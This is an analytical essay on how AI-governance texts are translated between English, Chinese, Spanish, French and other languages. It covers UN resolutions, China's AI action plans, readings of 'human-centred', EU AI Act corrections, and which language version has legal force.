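On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first on AI, without a vote. The United States led the work, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored the text. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a law-journal note, traces the resolution's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" to President Biden's 2023 executive order. The UN's translators therefore had to find equivalents for an American phrase.

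| English | Chinese | Spanish draft | Spanish, adopted | French draft | Russian, adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | 安全 | seguros | seguros | sûrs | безопасные |
| secure | 可靠 | protegidos | No separate word | sécurisés | защищенные |
| trustworthy | 值得信赖 | fiables | fiables | dignes de confiance | надежные |
| reliable | 可靠 | fiables | fiables | fiables | надежные |

The last row comes from a list of qualities in the preamble, where "reliable" appears separately.

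The adopted Chinese text has 安全、可靠和值得信赖, which translates back as "safe, reliable and trustworthy". It repeats the phrase about two dozen times without variation. The Chinese draft of 11 March, marked "Original: English", already had this wording in its title.

The UN General Assembly's Spanish draft, *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros, protegidos y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), includes *protegidos* ("protected") in its title. The adopted version, *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), drops the word, probably because the editors decided that *seguros*, which can mean both "safe" and "secure", made it unnecessary. *Fiables* translates "trustworthy", as it does in the Spanish AI Act.

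French is the only language in the table with a different word for each of the four English adjectives. The French wording comes from the draft, the UN General Assembly's *Saisir les possibilités offertes par des systèmes d'intelligence artificielle sûrs* (2024). The adopted Russian text has a separate word for "secure" but uses надежные, "reliable", for "trustworthy". In the Chinese text, the word that literally means "reliable" stands for "secure" instead.

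### Why the translators used 可靠

A Chinese translator who has used 安全 for "safe" needs another word for "secure". Merging the two, as the Spanish editors did, would make the Chinese list shorter than the English one.

The UN system does have a Chinese word for security, 安保, which Zhao also proposes for AI. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses it to distinguish nuclear security (核安保) from nuclear safety (核安全). But 安保 works better in names than as an adjective. 安保系统 normally means a system that guards something, such as alarms and cameras, rather than a system that is itself secure. 可靠 is an adjective that Chinese writers often pair with 安全, and it was available because the translators had 值得信赖 for "trustworthy".

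The resolution's translators needed 可靠 only where "safe" and "secure" stood side by side. In paragraph 6, they translated "security" as 安全, so "physical security" is 实体安全 and "artificial intelligence systems security" is 人工智能系统安全.

Because 可靠 stands for both "secure" and "reliable", one sentence in the Chinese preamble in effect requires reliable systems to be reliable. AGORA's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024) reproduces the English version, which defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as non-military systems that are human-centric, reliable, explainable and so on. The Chinese definition includes only that the systems are non-military and the stages of their life cycle. The sentence then says that such systems 必须 ("must") have the other qualities.

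The added "must" does not create a stricter duty, though it reads like one, because a preamble only gives the reasons for a resolution. The translators may simply have wanted to break up a very long English sentence. The French draft adds *doivent* ("must") in a later passage on approaches to governance.

The English definition does not explain "secure" either. Its list of qualities includes "privacy preserving" but not resistance to attack. An English reader sees the right word in the title but has to read further down to learn what it involves.

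### The Global AI Governance Action Plan

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference. One sentence in its opening uses 可靠 twice, first in a list of goals for AI and then in a description of the future that countries should create. The table compares the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs with Sinocism's unofficial translation, *Global Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), and the UN's Spanish version.

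| | Goals for AI | The future |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 安全性、可靠性、可控性和公平性 | 包容、开放、可持续、公平、安全和可靠 |
| Foreign ministry | "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness" | "inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, safe, and secure" |
| Sinocism | "safe, reliable, controllable, and fair" | "inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, secure, and trustworthy" |
| UN Spanish | seguridad, fiabilidad, controlabilidad e imparcialidad | inclusivo, abierto, sostenible, justo y seguro |

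The goals use China's own policy vocabulary. The Chinese text of the 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative has the same four nouns in the same order, and 可靠性 means reliability there. The official English versions of the two documents differ more than the Chinese texts do. The 2023 version translates 安全性 as "secure", and the 2025 version translates it as "safety".

The description of the future comes from the UN. Just before it, the plan refers to the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that UN members annexed to their Pact for the Future in September 2024. Our Future Agenda's *Download on the Global Digital Compact* quotes the Compact's aim of an "inclusive, open, sustainable, fair, safe and secure digital future for all". The plan uses six matching adjectives in the same order and adds only "and intelligent" after "digital". Its 可靠 therefore very probably comes from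 the Compact's Chinese text, where the UN's translators again had to translate "safe" next to "secure".

The foreign ministry's version restores the Compact's English wording instead of translating 可靠 literally. This is good practice with a borrowed phrase, because English readers can recognise the source. But they cannot see that 可靠 is also the root of the Chinese word for "reliability" earlier in the sentence.

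Sinocism, a newsletter about China, translates 安全 as "secure" and 可靠 as "trustworthy", although it translates 可靠性 as "reliable" a few lines earlier. "Trustworthy" is a possible translation of 可靠 on its own, but a reader who knew the Compact would not recognise the quotation and might think that China had dropped "safe" and added a promise about trust.

The Spanish version accompanies a letter from China's ambassador to the UN, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (Fu, 2025), and reduces the last two adjectives to the single word *seguro*. The UN document lists both Chinese and English as the plan's original languages. The Spanish translators apparently worked from the English, since the Chinese would more naturally have been translated as *seguro y fiable*.

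"Secure" almost certainly does not correspond to 可靠 everywhere in the plan. The fifth point calls for "secure, reliable open-source platforms", where the Chinese is almost certainly 安全可靠. "Secure" would then translate 安全, and 可靠 would again mean "reliable". The origin of a phrase is a better guide to what 可靠 means. In lists that Chinese officials wrote, it usually means dependable performance, while in phrases from UN texts it may stand for "secure".

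### Security inside reliability

Some Chinese experts include part of security in reliability. The Tsinghua CISS glossary, for example, includes "a certain level of resistance to malicious attacks" in its definition of reliability, and it defines predictability partly as resisting attacks and vulnerabilities. A reader who understood 可靠 this way would expect the face-recognition lock to withstand at least some burglars.

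"Reliable" and "secure" are still not equivalent. The glossary's definition of reliability concerns whether a system achieves its intended goals, so it does not clearly cover the thief who copies patient records. The glossary mentions data security separately, in its general description of trustworthy AI. A Chinese official who reads the UN resolution might also define reliability differently from the glossary.

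### Whether the commitment changes

A health official who drafted hospital guidance using only the resolution's Chinese title might ask for error rates, backup systems and records of breakdowns. The guidance could leave out attempts to hack the software, limits on who can change a model, and plans for stolen data. The official and an English reader would then give different answers to "what must they do?", one of the four questions used to decide whether a commitment has changed.

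Most of what the title loses appears elsewhere in the Chinese text. The preamble warns of threats from 恶意行为者 ("malicious actors"). Paragraph 6 encourages mechanisms to secure data, more investment in protecting AI systems, and ways for users and outsiders to report 技术漏洞 ("technical vulnerabilities") and misuse. An official who read the whole resolution would have little reason to think it covered only breakdowns.

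The resolution is also weak on the other three questions, whichever word it uses. The Assembly "encourages" states to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI "where appropriate" and in line with their own priorities. It sets no deadline and appoints nobody to check. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* notes that the text sets goals and principles but creates no rules. The Action Plan's opening is weaker still because it refers to a secure "future", which no inspector could test.

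Paragraph 2 of the resolution contains a less noticeable difference that has more effect on what states are asking for. In English, the Assembly stresses that "the standard of safe, secure and trustworthy" AI should promote digital transformation, not hinder it. The Chinese text stresses the need to 制定标准, "set standards", for such systems, and the French draft also calls for establishing standards. The Spanish and Russian texts refer only to the need for the systems themselves. A government that wanted new technical standards could quote the Chinese version of this sentence, but not the Spanish. No version obliges a particular body to write a standard by a particular date.

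The choice between "secure" and 可靠 would matter much more in a contract. If a city bought traffic-control software under a bilingual contract that said "secure" in English and 可靠 in Chinese, the supplier could cite the Chinese text and show that the software had run for a year with less than an hour of downtime. The city could cite the English and demand proof that hackers could not take over the traffic lights. The parties could avoid this dispute by using 网络安全 ("cybersecurity") in the Chinese text and listing the attacks that the software must withstand.

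## Human-centred, people-centred and the people

"Safe", "controllable" and "reliable" describe an AI system, while "human-centred" describes whom the system should serve. Governments rarely specify which humans they mean. They may mean each individual, whose rights others must respect even when this is inconvenient; humanity as a whole, which gains if AI helps researchers cure a disease; or the people as a political body, in whose name a government or party acts. If a health ministry stops epidemics early by analysing every patient's records without consent, the population benefits, but a patient who wanted to keep an illness private loses that privacy.

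Chinese has separate words for the individual (个人), humanity (人类) and the people (人民). The usual phrase in Chinese AI policy, 以人为本 (yǐ rén wéi běn, "taking people as the basis"), uses only 人, which can mean a person, people in general or human beings.

### From ancient statecraft to AI ethics

The phrase appears in the *Guanzi*, a collection of ancient Chinese writings on government. One passage advises rulers who want supremacy to begin by taking people as the basis, because the state is secure when this basis is in order and in danger when it is not. The people here are the ruler's subjects and source of strength. A wise ruler looks after them, but they have no rights against the ruler.

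Hu Jintao, who led the Communist Party from 2002 to 2012, made 以人为本 part of the Party's programme. The Central Committee adopted it in October 2003, together with the goal of balanced and sustainable development, after two decades in which officials had mainly pursued economic growth. At the 2007 Party Congress, Hu called 以人为本, officially translated as "putting people first", the core of the "Scientific Outlook on Development". During this period, the government abolished the agricultural tax and extended health insurance to the countryside.

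Hu explained in March 2004 that 以人为本 meant starting from the fundamental interests of "the masses of the people", a collective idea. But that same month, the national legislature added a sentence to the constitution under which the state respects and protects human rights.

Both ideas reappear in AI policy. China's 2021 ethical norms for AI put 以人为本 under the heading 增进人类福祉, "enhancing human well-being". Under the same paragraph, anyone who works with AI should respect human rights (人权) and give priority to the public interest. The paragraph has no rule for conflicts between the two, though "priority" suggests the public interest would prevail.

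### The Party's own phrase

以人民为中心 (yǐ rénmín wéi zhōngxīn), "taking the people as the centre", is more recent and more political. The Central Committee under Xi Jinping adopted it as a principle of development in October 2015, and Xi included it as one of 14 basic principles in his report to the 2017 Party Congress.

In Party theory, 人民 ("the people") is a political category whose opposite is the enemy. 公民 ("citizen") is the legal term and covers everyone with Chinese nationality, including convicted criminals. A dissident could therefore be a citizen with legal rights and still not belong to "the people". The Party also claims to represent the people's fundamental interests, so it decides what a policy centred on them requires.

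Two documents from November 2022 use these phrases for different audiences. On 7 November, the State Council published a white paper on cyberspace that credits the Party's leaders with following 以人民为中心 as they developed China's internet. Nine days later, China used 以人为本 in a position paper on AI ethics that it submitted to a weapons conference in Geneva. Other governments could endorse 以人为本 more easily, since it doesn't refer to a particular nation or to the Party.

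Chinese officials do not always divide the phrases this way. In March 2022 the Party and the State Council issued guidelines on science and technology ethics. One section shares a heading with the 2021 AI norms, "enhancing human well-being", but the guidelines use 以人民为中心 where the norms use 以人为本.

Three Chinese phrases correspond to "people-centred" in English. The official translation of Xi's 2017 report renders 以人民为中心 as "a people-centered approach", and China's foreign ministry later used the same English words for 以人为本. The UN General Assembly's Chinese resolutions use 以人为中心, which lacks only the 民 of the Party's phrase, for the "people-centred" Sustainable Development Goals. Someone translating "people-centred" back into Chinese could therefore choose any of the three.

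### People-centred, people-oriented or human-centred

The English text of the Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) advocates a "people-centered approach". Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented the paper on 16 November (Xinhua, 2022). Two days later, Wang reported the foreign ministry's account of it in the China Daily article *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (2022) and called the same idea "the people-oriented principle".

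Later translations also vary. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs used "people-centered" for the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023. But Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) has "human-centered", as does Lin's summary of Framework 2.0 in Science and Technology Daily.

| Date | Text | English, almost certainly for 以人为本 | Source of the English |
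|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2022 | Position paper on AI ethics | people-centered | The paper itself |
| 18 November 2022 | News report on the paper | people-oriented | China Daily |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | people-centered | Foreign ministry |
| July 2024 | News report on a UN resolution | human-centered | Xinhua |
| September 2024 | First AI Safety Governance Framework | people-centered | TC260 |
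| September 2025 | News summary of Framework 2.0 | human-centered | Science and Technology Daily |

The variation comes from state media. The official translations in the table all use "people-centered". Two other texts, in a bilingual collection that China (2025) sent to a UN commission, use the same term with British spelling. The difference between "people-oriented" in 2022 and "human-centered" in 2025 therefore does not show that China changed its policy.

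All three translations are defensible. "People-centred" keeps some of the ambiguity of 人, because "people" can mean several persons or a whole nation. "Human-centred" loses the national meaning and is closer to the EU's term, so it may suggest more agreement with European policy than there is. Engineers also use "human-centred" for products designed around the needs of their users, a meaning that has little to do with rights.

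### Whose rights the Initiative protects

The Global AI Governance Initiative follows 以人为本 with wording that is more informative than the phrase itself. It sets the common well-being of 人类 ("humanity") as the goal of AI, on condition that developers respect 人类权益, officially translated as "the rights and interests of humanity".

人类权益 ("the rights and interests of humanity") looks similar to 人权 ("human rights") but is much vaguer. Each person has human rights and can complain if someone violates them, whereas nobody can go to court on behalf of humanity. "Interests" also include things that no law protects. A later paragraph protects the lawful rights and interests of 各群体 ("various groups"), which still does not mean each member of a group.

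A commentary in China Daily (2023) changed the meaning again. It describes the Initiative, under the heading "AI for the People", as respecting "the rights and interests of the people". "Humanity" includes everyone, but a reader could easily take "the people" to mean the Chinese people. The change occurred between two English texts, so a bilingual glossary would not have prevented it.

To protect individuals, the Initiative calls for laws on personal privacy and opposes discrimination by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender. The 2022 position paper goes further, calling on governments to improve the ways people can withdraw consent to the use of their data. It also seeks compensation measures and guarantees of the public's right to know about AI and take part in decisions about it. The Initiative includes none of these requests, though both documents use the phrase "people-centered approach".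 Neither document is binding.

### 向善为民 and "humanity"

The first principle of the July 2025 Action Plan is 向善为民, literally "towards good, for the people". The plan does not contain 以人为本. 民 is the second character of 人民, and 为民 resembles the Party's old slogan 为人民服务, "serve the people".

| Version | Translation of 向善为民 |
|---|---|
| China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "AI for good and in service of humanity" |
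| Sinocism (2025), unofficial | "benefiting people" |
| UN Spanish, with Fu's letter | "para el bien y al servicio de la humanidad" |

The official English translation replaces "the people" with "humanity". The Chinese drafters could have written "humanity" here, since they used 造福人类 ("benefit humanity") a few lines earlier. Sinocism's translation is closer on this point, but it does not convey 向善 ("towards good") as a separate idea and loses the political overtone of 民 ("the people").

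Style may explain the Chinese wording. The plan lists six principles, each four characters long. China's 2024 Shanghai Declaration on AI has the longer pair 以人为本、智能向善 ("people-centred, AI for good"), which 向善为民 shortens to four characters. If the drafters only wanted a shorter version, "humanity" is a reasonable translation for a document addressed to the world.

The translation still affects what readers expect. An official in Kenya who reads the English will assume the principle covers Kenyans, while a Chinese reader may think first of a government serving its own people. The plan contains no test for whether an AI system meets the principle, so the official English changes the tone but not any commitment.

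China's newest text on the subject is a July 2026 action plan on international AI ethics. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the plan has "the global public good in mind" and calls for countries to act in light of their own national conditions. A country could cite those conditions to justify giving individuals either more or less protection than its neighbours do.

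### "Human-centric" in EU law

Article 1 of the AI Act promotes "human-centric" AI. The Act does not define the term, but Recital 6 describes AI as a tool for people, with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being. China's Initiative has almost the same goal.

By contrast, the Act ties this goal to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which has had the same legal force as the EU's treaties since 2009. Most of the Charter's rights, including privacy, the protection of personal data and a fair trial, belong to "everyone", meaning each person separately. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law. Governments may limit a right for the general interest, but under Article 52 the limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, and be necessary and proportionate.

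The French text of Article 1 uses *axée sur l'humain*, "centred on the human", and the German uses *auf den Menschen ausgerichtet*, "directed towards the human being". Both nouns are singular. They can refer to human beings in general, as "man" once did in English, but neither could mean a nation, which would be *le peuple* or *das Volk*. The French *l'humain* is slightly more abstract because it can also mean what is human as opposed to mechanical. A French translator of a Chinese text would have to choose between *l'humain* and *le peuple*, losing the ambiguity that "people-centred" preserves in English.

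These differences do not change anyone's rights, because other articles set out what an affected person can claim. Suppose recruitment software ranks an applicant last and the employer rejects her. EU law gives her several options:

- Under Article 85 of the AI Act, she can complain to the authority that supervises AI systems if she thinks the employer or the software company has broken the Act.
- Under Article 86, she can ask the employer to explain the software's role in the decision and the main reasons for it.
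- Under the EU's data-protection law, she can request a copy of her data, go to court and seek compensation for a violation.

Article 86 covers only decisions based on certain high-risk systems, and only if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for these systems, an applicant in December 2026 would do better to rely on data-protection law. The AI Act itself does not entitle her to compensation. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI.

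The EU's idea of human-centric AI also includes collective goods such as democracy and environmental protection. But the Act lists them as part of what fundamental rights protect, not as reasons to override those rights.

### The OECD's revised principle

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019. One principle, "Human-centred values and fairness", was that everyone involved in AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including dignity, privacy, equality and labour rights.

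In May 2024 the OECD members changed the heading to "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy" and moved "human-centred values" into the text below. They also changed "autonomy" to "autonomy of individuals" and added that efforts against disinformation should respect freedom of expression. The revision kept the idea of human-centred AI and made its individual meaning more explicit, since a government can easily endorse "human-centred" without accepting democracy or free speech.

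China is not an OECD member, but it belongs to the G20, which drew its AI principles from the OECD's in June 2019. The G20 text includes the OECD's 2019 heading and the words about human rights and democratic values below it. China has therefore endorsed an individual reading of "human-centred" at least once, in a non-binding text. The OECD's 2024 changes did not automatically apply to the G20 version.

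### The UN resolution that China sponsored

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on helping developing countries build their capacity in AI. China led the drafting. The June draft, *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024), lists 28 sponsors, including China. More than 140 countries had joined by the time of the vote, according to China Daily.

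According to one paragraph of the final text, the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), AI systems should be "human-centric" and fully respect human rights, while the information society should be "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented". "Human-centric" comes from the American-led resolution of March 2024, and "people-centred" from a 2003 UN summit in Geneva. The Chinese version of the summit's declaration uses 以人为本.

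Chinese makes less of a distinction between these terms. The American-led draft, the UN General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), uses "human-centric" and later "keeping the human person at the centre", which clearly suggests an individual. The Chinese version translates both as 以人为本. Little is lost, because 人权 ("human rights") appears next to the phrase each time.

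News summaries leave out more. Xinhua's English report and China Daily's Chinese one both list the principles of resolution 78/311 as human-centred AI, AI for good and benefits for humanity. Neither list includes human rights, though the resolution requires respect for them in three places. Someone who knew the resolution from these lists alone would think it supported only the collective reading of 以人为本, but its wording also supports the individual reading.

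China's resolution is still weaker on rights than the American-led one. The March text calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law, and it encourages human review or effective redress for people harmed by automated decisions. Resolution 78/311 has neither provision, partly because most of its paragraphs deal with training, money and infrastructure. It requires the secretary-general to report to the Assembly on developing countries' difficulties with AI. That is its easiest task to check, and it does not depend on what "human-centric" means.

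### Collective welfare or individual claims

One interpretation of 以人为本 is that it puts collective welfare and stability above individual claims. The term's history supports this, as does the priority that the 2021 norms give to the public interest. A more specific example is the first AI Safety Governance Framework, which promises a "people-centered approach" and then lists "challenging traditional social order" among the ethical risks of AI. The Framework warns that AI may change traditional views on employment, fertility and education. If many women decided not to have children after talking to a chatbot, this would fit its description of a risk, even if each woman regarded her decision as a free choice.

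Article 51 of the Chinese constitution also says that citizens who exercise their rights may not harm the interests of the state, society or the collective. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution, so a citizen who objects to a surveillance law has no equivalent of a case under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

Chinese rules also give individuals protections they can enforce. Under Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse one made by software alone. Article 50 lets people sue a company that rejects their request to exercise rights over personal data. A company that harms someone by mishandling data has to pay damages unless it can prove it was not at fault.

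People in China have used the courts this way. In 2019 a wildlife park in Hangzhou told annual pass holders they would have to scan their faces to get in. Guo Bing, a law lecturer, sued. A court ordered the park to pay Guo 1,038 yuan (about $160) and delete the facial data, and in 2021 an appeal court told it to delete Guo's fingerprints too. Since June 2025, national rules have barred organisations from making face recognition the only way to verify someone's identity if another method would serve the same purpose.

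The Framework also contains passages about individuals, which would make little sense if 以人为本 referred only to the collective. It tells developers to protect users' legal rights to control their data, to be informed and to choose, and calls for strict measures against systems that misuse people's queries to profile their personalities.

Both interpretations are partly right, and which fits better depends on whom the complaint is against. A Chinese citizen has rights similar to a European's against a company, but much weaker rights against the state. The Personal Information Protection Law covers government bodies, but they do not need consent to process personal data for their legal duties, and they do not have to tell people about it if doing so would impede those duties. If a government body breaks the rules, the law relies mainly on a higher authority to order a correction. The phrase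 以人为本 does not create this difference, and replacing it with 以人民为中心 would not remove anyone's right to sue a company.

### A city that monitors everyone

Suppose a city combines street cameras, phone locations, bus cards and hospital records to predict where residents will need buses and ambulances. Ambulances arrive two minutes sooner and save lives, but nobody can opt out. Whether this is human-centred AI depends on whether "human" means each individual resident or the population as a whole.

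| Who the "human" is | What the city has to show | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| Each individual | That monitoring each resident is lawful, necessary and proportionate | Any resident |
| Humanity | That people are better off overall | Nobody in particular |
| The people | That the system serves the people's interests as the Party understands them | Mainly the Party |

The shorter waiting times would satisfy the second test and probably the third. They would not be enough for the first, because a resident could ask why the city needs to know her name and illnesses to plan a bus route when anonymous passenger counts might work as well.

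Chinese law only partly follows the collective reading here. Article 26 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows cameras that identify people in public places only if they are necessary for public security, and requires clear signs. The city may not use the images for anything else without each person's separate consent. Planning bus routes is not public security, so this part of the system appears to break the law. The city might argue that ambulances are a matter of public safety, and a resident would struggle to persuade a court otherwise. But a lawyer who relied only on 以人为本 to advise the city would miss the legal problem.

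In the EU, the resident's strongest argument would come from the Charter. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies store data about everyone's communications and locations. The directive served the public purpose of fighting serious crime, but the court found that it interfered with privacy and data protection more than was strictly necessary. The city's system would face the same objection, even if most residents liked it.

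The AI Act adds less protection than its first article suggests. If the city used the system to decide which emergency calls to answer first, the high-risk rules would eventually apply, and a caller who had to wait too long could ask for an explanation under Article 86. If it scored residents on their behaviour on buses and used the scores to deny them housing, this could fall under the Act's ban on social scoring. But if the city only watched a resident and made no decision about her, she could not use Article 86. She would have to rely on the Charter and data-protection law, neither of which contains the term "human-centric".

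## Which language version counts in law

When two versions of a text differ, the legal result depends on which are authentic texts, meaning they have full legal force. An EU regulation has 24 authentic texts, and a Chinese law has one. Treaties usually specify their authentic texts in a closing clause. UN resolutions are published in six official languages, but few resolutions are legally binding.

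### Treaties

Article 33 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties explains how to read a treaty with several language versions:

1. Find the authentic texts. They have equal authority unless the treaty provides, or the parties agree, that one of them prevails. A version in any other language is only a translation, unless the parties have made it authentic.
2. Presume that the terms mean the same in every authentic text.
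3. If a comparison shows a difference, apply the ordinary rules of interpretation. These start from the usual meaning of the words, their context and the treaty's purpose. The drafting history can help if the meaning is still unclear.
4. If the difference remains, adopt the meaning that best reconciles the texts, given the treaty's object and purpose.

China has joined the convention. The United States has not, but the International Court of Justice regards the fourth step as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined.

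The court relied on this rule in 2001 to decide whether its own emergency orders were binding. Two years earlier it had told the United States to take all measures at its disposal to keep Walter LaGrand, a German citizen, alive while the court considered Germany's case. Arizona executed LaGrand the same day. The English text of the court's statute refers to measures that "ought to be taken", which sounds like advice, while the French text says *doivent être prises*, "must be taken". The judges therefore looked to the statute's purpose and held that the orders were binding, since a court cannot settle a dispute if one side may destroy what the dispute is about before the judgment.

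Legal scholars doubt that Article 33 provides as much certainty as it seems to. Martino, in *Determining Indeterminacy*, calls it "a mere veneer of certainty". *Reconciling divergent meanings in the interpretation of multilingual treaties* proposes a three-step method because judges have little practical guidance on when to compare texts. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements are authentic in English, French and Spanish, but Condon, in *Plurilingual Interpretation in WTO Panel and Appellate Body Reports*, finds that WTO practice departs significantly from Article 33. According to *Article 37*, a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention, courts often prefer the clearer text or the one in the language they know best. English-speaking judges might therefore give the Chinese text of an AI treaty less weight than Article 33 requires.

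The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is authentic only in English and French, so a Chinese translation of it has no authority. A treaty between China and the United States would probably have equally authoritative Chinese and English texts. If it required "safety" tests in English and 安全 tests in Chinese, a reading limited to safety would fit both texts, because 安全 means both safety and security. But judges might hesitate to adopt it if the treaty's main purpose was to stop terrorists from stealing AI models.

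### The EU's 24 equal versions

All official language versions of the AI Act have equal legal force, even though officials mostly drafted it in English. A French company therefore cannot dismiss *contrôle humain* as a poor translation of "human oversight", and a German court cannot rely on the German text alone.

In *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (1982), the EU's Court of Justice set out when a country's highest court may interpret EU law itself instead of referring the question to the Court. The answer must be so obvious that courts in other member states would agree, and the judges must compare the language versions before they conclude this. Applied literally, this requirement would mean reading 24 languages. The Court relaxed it in its 2021 *Consorzio* judgment, as LexisPSL's *Preliminary references and the right of courts of last resort* (2021) explains. National judges need not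 examine every version, but they must consider any differences they know about.

If versions differ, the Court looks to the purpose and general scheme of the law, and no single version can override the others. The extra *allein* ("solely") in the German text of Article 14 would probably have little effect under this approach, because the rule's purpose is to prevent action on unconfirmed matches.

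*The duty to compare language versions of EU law* (Van der Jeught, 2026) analyses *On Air Media*, an October 2025 judgment in which the right to keep public money depended on a Romanian mistranslation. An EU regulation excludes companies in financial difficulty from certain state aid, but makes an exception for small companies less than three years old. The Romanian version mistakenly applied the exception to small companies that were "at least three years" old. In 2020, two companies, aged 13 and 18, each received about €1,945 in pandemic aid. The European Commission corrected the Romanian text in 2021, and the authorities demanded the money back in 2022.

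The Court held that the correction applied from the day the original regulation took effect, since otherwise two incompatible rules would have been in force for more than six years. But the companies could keep the money, because the Romanian authorities had granted it under a clear text, the Commission had approved the aid scheme, and nothing in the wording gave the companies a reason to check other language versions.

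The Dutch version of an animal welfare directive set rules for calves tied with chains, and Dirk Endendijk, a Dutch farmer, had tied 25 calves with rope. In 2008 the Court held that the rules covered rope too, because other language versions used general words such as "tether". A Dutch court then found Endendijk guilty but imposed no penalty. The Dutch text was not corrected until 2015.

Van der Jeught finds these judgments hard to reconcile because the Dutch wording also looked clear. He argues that people should have no duty to compare versions. Mańko's *Multilingualism, Divergent Authentic Versions of a Legal Rule* (2016) proposes letting people use the version in their own language as a defence, especially in tax, customs and criminal cases. Few people could compare versions anyway. The Court of Justice of the European Union cites an estimate that only about 13 percent of adults in the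 EU can communicate in English at a very high level.

The objection is that the same act could then be legal in one country and illegal in another until someone noticed the error. The Dutch court avoided most of this problem by giving the rule one meaning across the EU without punishing a farmer who had followed the Dutch text.

### Corrections to the AI Act

Mistakes confined to one language version are common. Research cited by Van der Jeught found that 36 percent of the updated versions of EU regulations involve corrections, nearly always to particular language versions. Many of these corrections are trivial. For example, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrección de errores del Reglamento (UE) 2024/1689* (2026) only removes stray letters from the numbering of an annex.

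Other errors in the AI Act changed its meaning. The Council of the European Union's *Legislative acts and other instruments* (2025) listed corrections to nine language versions in September. The Council circulated Dutch and Slovenian corrections in December, and Czech ones in another notice with the same title (2026).

| Language and place | Original wording | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| German, Article 3(40) | A system performs "biometric categorisation" if it is a necessary side function of another commercial service | Unless it is such a side function |
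| Swedish, Article 3(3) | A provider may be someone who "has" an AI system and markets it | Someone who has a system developed and markets it |
| Czech, Article 19 | "Users" must keep a high-risk system's logs | "Providers" must keep them |
| Dutch, Recital 19 | Online spaces are covered, because they are not physical | They are not covered |
| Spanish, Article 3(60) | *Ultrasuplantación* for "deepfake" | *Ultrafalsificación* |

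The most serious error was the missing German *nicht* ("not") in the definition of biometric categorisation systems. Article 5 bans such systems if they infer characteristics such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The ban took effect in February 2025, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Berichtigung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) corrected the definition only on 9 October. Until then, the German definition covered an online shop's filter for trying on glasses, but not a separate program that guessed people's religion from their faces.

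The correction appeared on the same day as the *On Air Media* judgment, but the judgment does not settle whether a German company could rely on the old wording. The judgment concerned a formal correcting regulation, whereas the Council corrected the AI Act through a simpler procedure for "obvious errors". A company that had sold the religion-guessing program could argue that the German text was clear. An authority could reply that Recital 16 of the same German text excludes mere side functions, so a careful reader would have noticed the contradiction.

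The Czech error shifted a duty to keep logs from providers to deployers. Article 26 already requires deployers to keep logs, so the Czech text left providers without a logging duty of their own. The error has probably done little harm, since the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

The Dutch mistake is easy to spot because the sentence contradicts itself, and it creates no duty because it is in a recital. The Official Journal of the European Union (2025) also printed the Spanish change on 9 October. This change makes the term more accurate, because *suplantación* suggests impersonating a person and deepfakes can also show places or events. It does not affect what anyone must do, because the rest of the definition stayed the same.

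### Chinese law

In mainland China only the Chinese text of a law has legal force. Under the Legislation Law, the standard text of a national law is the one in the legislature's gazette, which is in Chinese. Government bodies publish English versions of some rules, but only for reference.

The Chinese text takes precedence even over an official translation. When the national legislature approved an English version of Hong Kong's Basic Law in 1990, it specified that the Chinese text would prevail if the two differed. Hong Kong's own ordinances are an exception, because their Chinese and English texts are equally authentic. Courts there reconcile differences under a rule that closely follows Article 33 of the Vienna Convention.

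A foreign company that relies on an English version of a mainland rule therefore bears the risk of any translation error. For example, a company that trusted Geopolitechs' translation of the 2026 ethics measures might revise its project and start work at once, but it would have no right to continue if the committee rejected the project at the second review.

The company would also have a weaker excuse than the Romanian firms, which relied on a text the EU itself had published as law. Chinese law generally exempts a company from administrative penalties if it can prove it was not at fault. But a regulator could reasonably expect a business operating in China to read the rules in Chinese or hire someone who can.

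English versions are still useful for learning which rules exist and roughly what they require. Before acting on an English version, a company should have a lawyer check it against the current Chinese text, in particular to see whether the translator worked from a draft and whether each duty uses 应 ("shall") or 宜 ("should").

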